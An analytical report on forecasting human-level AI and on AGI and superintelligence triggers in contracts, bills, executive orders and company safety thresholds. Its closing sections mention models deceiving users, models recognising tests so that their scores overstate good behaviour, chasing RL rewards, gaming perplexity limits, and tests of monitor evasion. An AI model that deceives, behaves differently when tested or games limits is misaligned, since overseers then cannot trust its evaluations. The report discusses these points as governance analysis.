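Incentives can also favor late dates, as they did when AI researchers avoided the subject of general intelligence to protect their reputations. So motives alone don't show which side is wrong, and it is better to check how accurate each group's past forecasts were. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, followed by AI experts, while company leaders had been slightly too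 optimistic. In his view, it would have worked well to assume that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a long-standing problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, but by September it had reached 94 percent.

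Todd favors early dates and scored his own forecasts along with others', but the numbers are easy to check. They are a good reason to discount late dates that assume slow progress in AI's abilities. They are weaker evidence against late dates based on bottlenecks. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

### How to report a date

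A forecaster who gives a year for human-level AI should first describe the event in enough detail that an opponent could tell whether it had happened, and say who will decide. If she is forecasting what a panel or website will conclude, she should say so, since the verdict may come years after AI gains the ability. She should also give the day she made the forecast. The November dates from the AI Futures Project and the December 2024 dates from AI Impacts appeared within two months of each other, but the researchers had seen very different AI when they made their forecasts.

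Anyone who reports a forecast should give a range as well as a median and state the assumptions behind it. For LEAP, an accurate short report would be that in spring 2026 the median expert's answers implied about a 20 percent chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. A report of the AI Futures Project's forecast should say that it assumes nobody deliberately slows development. Sarma and colleagues would go further and have forecasters give different dates for different policies, because a minister deciding on funding or restrictions needs to know how the choice would change the date.

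A forecaster who uses several definitions should give a date for each, not an average. If she already knows which way she is likely to revise her forecast next, she should revise it now, because her current forecast should reflect the change she expects. FutureSearch makes this point about its own forecasts.

Different decisions depend on different parts of a forecast's range. AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for HLMI, but also a 10 percent chance by 2027. A pension fund choosing investments for the typical case could reasonably plan around 2047. A government that would need ten years to prepare, and would suffer badly if it were late, should already have started preparing for 2027.

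## Contracts and laws that turn on human-level AI

A contract or law can use the human-level threshold as a trigger, a condition that brings duties or rights into force once AI meets it. A forecaster who dates "AGI" without defining it can explain later what she meant, but a contract or law needs a clear definition from the start because money or a prison sentence may depend on it. Companies and lawmakers have tried to write such triggers several times since 2019, mostly without settling what an AI would have to do to meet them.

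### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's public statements about the arrangement in chronological order. According to Willison, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI.

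The public definition of AGI, in OpenAI's Charter, came with no test. Fortune (2025) reports that until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* places the decision with the company's board. An early declaration would have freed OpenAI from the claims of Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into it. Microsoft stood to benefit from a later declaration and reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. But OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money, so the right to declare AGI was probably more useful as a threat than it would have been if OpenAI had used it.

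In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had made the definition concrete in an undisclosed agreement the year before. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, or about $100 billion. This test does not measure human ability. A system could pass it by selling advertisements, and one that outperformed people at most work might fail it if competitors drove prices down. The test did protect Microsoft, whose rights could not lapse until OpenAI had systems capable of earning the investors' full return.

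Fletcher and Khan ask how an AI would "generate" a profit, and whether it would have to create new economic value by itself. They point out that if a product's ordinary profits count, the clause amounts to a time limit. Based on the revenues of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, they estimate that limit at perhaps ten years. Any dispute over the accounting would have delayed a declaration, which would have helped Microsoft.

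#### The expert panel

In October 2025 the companies gave the last word to outsiders. OpenAI (2025) announced that OpenAI would still declare AGI but that an independent panel of experts would then have to verify it. Several rights depended on the verdict:

- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
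- Microsoft's exclusive rights to the technology, and its cloud service's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers, would last "until" AGI.

Microsoft's rights to use the models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. OpenAI therefore still gained from an early finding that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft from a late one, but Microsoft no longer risked losing all its rights.

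The process OpenAI described began only when OpenAI declared AGI, so the panel could stop a premature declaration but could do nothing about a late one. A company might want to wait for reasons outside the contract, such as avoiding attention from regulators. Fletcher and Khan suggest that a threshold like this one may reward companies for delaying a declaration and being vague about what their models can do, even if the technology stays the same.

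OpenAI's announcement did not explain who would choose the experts, and that choice could easily decide the verdict. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, 22.3 percent of researchers thought that AGI already existed. A panel of five drawn at random from such a group would have about an 8 percent chance of a majority for AGI. If OpenAI picked two members who thought AGI existed and the other three were drawn at random, the chance would be about 53 percent (1 − 0.777³), because one more believer would be enough. If Microsoft instead picked two who did not, the other three would all have to be believers, and the chance would be about 1 percent (0.223³). A fixed definition would narrow these differences, and the contract contained one, which the two companies described in February 2026 as unchanged.

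#### Dates instead of AGI

Two months later the companies dropped the trigger. OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. In return, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison takes it to mean that the clause no longer applies, and notes that the technology site The Verge does too.

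Under these terms, neither company gains from an early or late declaration of AGI. Brockman told reporters in September 2026 that he thought AI had reached AGI, but this had no effect on the published terms. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have submitted the same claim to the panel and, if the panel agreed, stopped sharing its revenue.

Microsoft and OpenAI had strong reasons to define human-level AI precisely and could pay for excellent lawyers, yet they settled on two calendar years and a sum of money instead. Dates suited them because both wanted predictable payments. A safety law cannot as easily replace a definition with a date, because the harm it is meant to prevent depends on what AI can do.

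### Musk's claim about GPT-4

People outside a contract can also have an interest in when its AGI clause is triggered. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, has sued the company. According to Fletcher and Khan, his filings assert that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had already achieved a form of AGI. If so, a license limited to pre-AGI technologies would not cover them, and OpenAI's most valuable partnership would have been selling technology it had no right to sell. Musk gains from an early date for AGI, as OpenAI once did, but he would use it against OpenAI.

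His claim is correct under a weak enough definition, such as "Emerging AGI", the level that Morris and colleagues gave the chatbots of 2023. It fails under the Charter's stricter definition. On GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI with experienced professionals, GPT-4o won or tied only 12.4 percent of the time, according to OpenAI figures reported by the Argentine news site Infobae. Any judge who ruled on the claim would first have to choose a definition, and that choice would decide the matter.

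### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A badly worded criminal law is harder to escape than a bad contract clause, which companies can renegotiate, as Microsoft and OpenAI did twice in six months. On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The act would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligence, and would pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need approval to deploy those other advanced systems.

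Individual violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary for the public, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

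When the sponsors introduced the bill on September 23, they described a different ban from the one they had described under the same name twenty days earlier. Their press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Under this wording, an AI that only equals humans no longer qualifies. The new wording also replaces "a broad range" with "most" and drops the words about easy modification.

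#### The wording and the usual meaning

Superintelligence normally means AI well beyond human level. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it as a theoretical AI that would surpass AGI, which is supposed to equal human reasoning. Most people would call an AI that "matches" humans across a broad range of tasks AGI, and a fairly undemanding version of it.

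The meaning of these terms has shifted a lot in other American bills. A defense bill, as summarised by the legislation tracker BillTrack50, defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, and would have a committee help the Department of Defense plan how to adopt it. Under the first version of the Sanders and Casar definition, building such systems would be a crime.

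A Senate bill from 2025 set a higher standard. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it defines superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods in open-ended environments and can match or exceed humans across most domains. Such an AI might also modify itself to get around human control. These conditions bring the definition closer to what people fear about superintelligence. The bill's consequence was also milder, a government testing program with fines for developers who did not take part.

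#### The wording and current systems

Whether the September 3 wording covers AI that companies already sell depends mostly on who counts as "human". If it means a typical professional, a prosecutor would have a good case that the wording does cover it. GPT-5.4 equalled or beat professionals in 83 percent of GDPval comparisons six months before Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and GDPval's 44 occupations are a broad range by any ordinary standard. The case is stronger if "human" means an average adult, who cannot do most of those jobs. A defense lawyer would reply that "human cognitive performance" means the best that humans can do, and that no system matches the best people across a broad range of work.

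The lawyer could also point to the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects on which the best published score is 41.3 percent. But the definition covers domains "or" tasks, so the prosecutor needs only enough tasks of the right kind, and these don't have to include freelance projects.

The words about easy modification widen the definition further. Changing two settings in the harness is an easy modification, and it nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A company could test a model, find it below human level, and still break the law because a customer with better software could raise it above that level.

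The September 23 wording leaves more room for doubt. "Exceeds" excludes equality, and "most domains" cannot be applied without a list of domains. The ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use would not settle a case, because a full score means only matching a well-educated adult. On a list of office occupations, a 2026 model might exceed the typical worker in more than half of them.

The bill's structure suggests that its sponsors did not mean to ban every leading model. A permanent ban that broad would have covered nearly all "advanced AI", so the bill would not have needed a separate, temporary pause for it. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. A court that considered this evidence would probably read the definition narrowly, but an engineer who relied on that reading would risk 20 years in prison.

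#### The sponsors' case

Sanders told reporters that if company leaders admit they are losing control of AI, it is irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. He fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, as well as damage to democratic institutions and the financial system. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his announcement also cited the July attack on Hugging Face. Casar adds that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take.

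Some people who build these systems agree. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

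One argument for a ban that takes effect early is that developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A law that waited for AI to exceed every human might come into force after somebody had built the dangerous system, whereas a threshold at or slightly below human level would leave a safety margin. The bill also has companies submit plans to the department before development starts, which would help those unsure whether their system would meet the threshold. However, the sponsors have not presented the low threshold as a deliberate safety margin. They have publicly warned about machines that humans cannot control, but a system can match a tax adviser and still be controllable.

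#### Objections

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' September press release gives the objection some support. It lists things they say AI has recently proved able to do, including hacking into computers, creating new viruses and automating research into smarter AI.

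The bill also bans what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify one's own functions. Deception is the weakest of these as a legal test. Models already mislead their users at times, so a ban on any system capable of deceiving a person would cover chatbots from 2023. Help with weapons is easier to test for, but it is unrelated to whether a system matches people in general.

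Groups worried about AI are divided over the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement.

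The Los Angeles Times judged in September that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the sponsors want the bill to be a priority for a Democratic majority (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). But President Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence". Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so the Democrats could not do it alone. Unfinished bills also lapse when the new Congress begins in January. If Sanders and Casar reintroduce theirs, they could choose between their two definitions.

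### Super intelligence by executive order

While Sanders and Casar were trying to ban superintelligence, the White House applied the term to all AI. Trump complained to the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and on September 29 he signed Executive Order 14434. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that are not statutes. Earlier regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are.

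The order justifies the new name on the grounds that today's leading systems go well beyond imitating parts of human intelligence. But until the President or Congress changes the legal definition, "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. That includes both a program that scores loan applications and GPT-6 Astra. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the defense news site Defense One, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

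Lawyers expect the new name to have little effect at first. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the scope of federal law. A new statutory definition would matter much more, because many contract requirements, reporting duties and grant programs use the current one. If Congress limited the definition to the most advanced systems, rules that now cover ordinary software might no longer apply to it. Companies could also face inconsistent federal and state rules, according to the same analysis.

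The order gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose that new definition. No proposal seems to have become public by early December, but one may exist, since the order only requires Kratsios to send it to the President.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded the day after Trump signed his order. Newsom's own order, quoted in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*, directs state agencies to keep calling the technology artificial intelligence, whatever the federal government calls it, unless the law requires otherwise. In it, Newsom also accuses Washington of changing a name instead of dealing with safety risks. Neither order changes what companies may build.

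Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, will make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that the agency could issue guidance or question companies about the wording of their filings. A binding rule would probably need a formal process to weigh its costs, and companies could challenge the rule as compelled speech.

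By the end of 2026, American officials were using "superintelligence" to describe at least four different sets of systems, none of which fit the word's usual meaning.

| Where the term appears | What it covers | Systems of late 2026 that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's definition, the usual one | AI far above humans in virtually all domains | None |
| 2025 Senate bill | AI that works alone for long periods, matches humans in most domains and might modify itself to escape control | Probably none, though people could argue about the best agents |
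| Sanders and Casar, September 3 | AI that matches humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so | Arguably all the leading models |
| Sanders and Casar press release, September 23 | AI that exceeds humans across most domains | Depends on which humans and which domains |
| Executive Order 14434 | Everything that federal law calls AI | All of them, including simple prediction software |

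### How these triggers fail

Most of these triggers do not include a test. The Charter and both versions of the Sanders and Casar definition compare AI with humans, but none specifies which humans or which tasks. Good comparisons with people are also becoming harder to find. Infobae reports that in September 2026 the tester Artificial Analysis switched the anchor for its version of GDPval from human professionals to an AI model. That is a reasonable way to rank models, but it would not help a regulator prove that a system exceeded humans.

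When a contract has no test for human-level AI, the parties end up bargaining, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. A criminal law without a test can be unenforceable, because American courts may strike down a law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. Until a court ruled, cautious companies would stay far below the threshold while reckless ones risked crossing it, so the law would do least to restrain the reckless. The Sanders and Casar bill provides for a scientific advisory board, which could write a test if the law required one.

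A trigger can also fail because the judge has a stake in the answer. OpenAI was the clearest case, since it could have ended its partner's rights by declaring AGI. Government officials have interests too. Sanders and Casar would have a cabinet department enforce the ban, and the President would choose its head. The department might never find superintelligence under Trump, who wants to encourage it, but might find it quickly under a president who agreed with Sanders. An independent panel reduces this problem only if neither side controls who sits on it and either side can ask it to rule. Only OpenAI could ask the October 2025 panel to rule.

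Executive Order 14434 attaches no condition to its new label, so the label cannot trigger anything by itself, but it can interfere with triggers elsewhere. For example, an insurance policy might exclude losses caused by "superintelligence" without defining the word. Before September 2026, that exclusion would have applied to nothing in existence. An insurer could now argue that, in the federal government's usage, it applies to every claim that involves a spam filter. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the White House used the new term for America.gov, a portal that answers questions about public services, which is not the kind of system that sponsors of a superintelligence ban want to protect people from.

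The remaining failure is that AI may have crossed the line before the rule takes effect. If Musk's filing is correct, this happened to the 2019 license, and AI arguably already met the September 3 definition on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. Delay makes this failure more likely. The slower of METR's two recent estimates has time horizons doubling every 131 days. At that rate, the length of task that AI can manage grows nearly fiftyfold in two years, and a major law can take that long to pass. A definition that describes a distant system when it is drafted may describe an ordinary product by the time the president signs it.

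When that happens, the authorities can enforce the rule against products that millions of people use, interpret it so narrowly that it covers nothing, or ignore it. Drafters can easily guard against this by naming some existing systems that the rule covers and some that it doesn't. If the sponsors of a ban intend to cover GPT-6 Astra, they should say so and defend the choice. If they don't intend to cover it but can't explain why their definition excludes it, the definition needs more work.

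## Thresholds proposed in place of human parity

Drafters who cannot define human level can use a different threshold. Proposed thresholds depend on whether AI has had a certain effect on the world, whether it has a particular dangerous ability, how much computing power was used to train a model, or how far AI has surpassed people.

### Effects on the world

Fully automated AI research is one of the milestones Toner prefers to "AGI". It could set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly designs a better one. This milestone covers a single line of work, so it could come well before capability parity. An AI that did everything an AI researcher does might still be very bad at negotiating a lease or calming a patient. The milestone could also come after parity under the weaker definitions, because a system that only equals the median skilled adult would probably not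 replace a leading laboratory's best people.

Another proposed threshold is AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause job losses from which workers never recover. People displaced by machines could usually move to new work, but an AI that learned new jobs as quickly as a person would take those too. Most definitions of human level concern what a system can do, not how fast it learns. A developer could therefore reach parity on a fixed list of tasks by training a system on each one for years, without making it adaptable. A system could also be as adaptable as humans before it reaches parity, if it starts out knowing less than an adult but learns a job the way an apprentice does.

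Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else, so it could dispense with them. It will probably come after parity in office work, because it would have to run mines, power stations and factories. But it would not need parity at everything, since a system that ran a chip factory badly and could not write a decent novel might still keep itself going.

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a broader milestone called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". PASTA is AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. This includes laboratory experiments, so it needs either robots or people willing to follow the AI's instructions. It could arrive before parity, because science does not require every human skill. But progress would be uneven, since a computer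 can check a proof in hours, while a drug trial takes years even if AI designed the drug.

The most common effect-based term is *transformative AI*, which Open Philanthropy defined in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, made this measurable in 2020 by asking when AI could make the world economy grow ten times as fast, at roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. World output doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent growth and in less than three at 30 percent. AI could reach this threshold long after parity if firms take decades to reorganise around it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or before parity if it speeds up research while still worse than people at many ordinary tasks.

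Statistical offices already measure economic growth, but according to Toner, some of the people who have thought most about the question expect huge transformations that may not produce startling economic numbers. She prefers indicators based on energy use, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

Nobody would dispute that this had happened, but a government that waited for it would have no time left to prepare. Effect-based milestones therefore suit forecasters, who need to explain what they expect, better than they suit regulators.

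### Specific abilities

AI companies' safety policies mostly set thresholds for abilities that could cause serious harm, regardless of what else the system can do. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic's original policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then made such frameworks part of state law.

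#### AI research

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's current policy. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This is still capability parity, but with the staff of one company, who are much easier to identify than "humans". Anthropic does not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model as of November 2026, is close to meeting it.

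The second way for Anthropic to meet the threshold is to observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling the researchers' productivity.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on an 11-week investigation by METR, in which employees with access to Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal. Yet the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, as measured by a composite score of their test results. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

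The 95 percent confidence interval for that 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Since the threshold is 2, the best measurement so far does not show whether Anthropic is above or below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

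On 10 November, in a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than on anything it had observed in current ones. There is good reason to count expectations, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the scores acts late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

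Anthropic had earlier relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) objected in May that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people judge such things badly.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set the "critical" level of AI self-improvement at either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that doubled its pace of progress could pass Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's.

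#### Weapons and hacking

Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons usually compare what a person can do with the AI to what the same person can do without it. OpenAI's 2025 framework set its "high" level at meaningfully helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat, and its "critical" level at helping an expert develop a dangerous new one. Neither level requires the AI to match a biologist. A model much worse at biology than a biologist could still cause a disaster if it explained one crucial step to the wrong person.

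Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use written questions, harmless substitutes and specialists' opinions. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and admitted that this had not worked as planned. Its models had come close to the thresholds, but the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). Anthropic activated stricter safeguards anyway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that in August the company changed its thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for AI research. Companies should improve their definitions as they learn from testing, but a threshold is a weak constraint if a company can rewrite it as its models approach it.

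Hacking is easier to test, because testers can build a copy of a network and see whether the model breaks in. OpenAI's "critical" level in 2025 included finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. This threshold delayed GPT-6 Astra. A successful break-in proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor harness.

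A capability threshold also needs a consequence for crossing it. Anthropic once promised not to train models beyond certain thresholds without adequate safeguards, but it withdrew that promise in February. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company will no longer halt development of a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that stopping while others carried on could make the world less safe. He may be right, but crossing a threshold now mainly commits Anthropic to further safeguards and reports.

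### Training compute

Legislators have preferred thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. Under California's law, the total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

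Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of full speed, for a total of 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The training run passes the European threshold after about two weeks and the American threshold after about five months. The company can calculate this before it starts, so a law can impose duties on a model that doesn't exist yet, which no test of ability allows.

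Compute is nevertheless a loose guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, it would drop from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵ in about two years (3^2.1 ≈ 10). A fixed compute threshold would then miss models with the abilities it was meant to catch.

Something like this has already happened. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Those models fall below the threshold in both state laws. In California, a company that has trained even one model above the threshold keeps its general duties, but it does not have to publish a release report for its smaller models. METR's finding supports the same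 conclusion, because a rule based only on faster growth in compute would not have detected that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

The European act's compute threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Used this way, a compute count is an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and it saves a university with a small model from having to prove that the model is harmless.

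### Distance from people

All these thresholds would be crossed once and for all, whereas OpenAI's leaders have proposed a series of limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 and summarised in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and Brockman call on the industry to limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system (one that reliably wants what its makers intend) could slip beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each one, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards.

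Altman and Brockman think the first of these tests should concern monitorability, meaning whether people can still tell what a model is doing and why. They propose using perplexity and other evaluations to set the limits.

#### What perplexity measures

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

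Suppose a text continues with three tokens, and a model had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its *loss* is the average of the negative logarithms:

loss = (ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 8) / 3 = 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and here it is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have given the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

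Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own figures eight days earlier. They are based on internal OpenAI code held out of training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared along the way. The perplexities below assume that the published values are natural logarithms.

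| Loss | Perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.1 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text, and that later methods mostly make use of that intelligence. A limit on perplexity therefore covers abilities that nobody has thought of testing. He expects more transformative abilities in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and admits that OpenAI does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to cross common limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's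 written reasoning.

He also concedes that companies use different data, that the number does not correspond to any particular task, that reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

Another problem with using perplexity to measure distance from people is that nobody has published a human perplexity for OpenAI's code. A human figure would not help much anyway. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that fairly small language models already beat people at predicting the next token, though those models were far worse than people at nearly everything else. Perplexity can rank models against one another, but somebody would still have to decide which value counts as "too far beyond us".

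#### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The main limitation is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家 reports that Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with a composite capability score that Anthropic uses.

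| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed the same problem over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly equal losses, although they are almost three years apart.

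Kaplan also expects companies to game any loss limit, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an absurd example. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test data, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

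The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If a training exercise rewards the wrong thing, the model may learn to chase the score, or worse. Anthropic's automated tests found less misaligned behavior in its larger recent models (a score of 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, against 3.19 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5), so a cap might leave developers with worse-behaved models. But Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their good scores may overstate how well they behave.

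Kaplan suggests instead combining scores taken after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, figures on how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors who work inside the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to build its successor.

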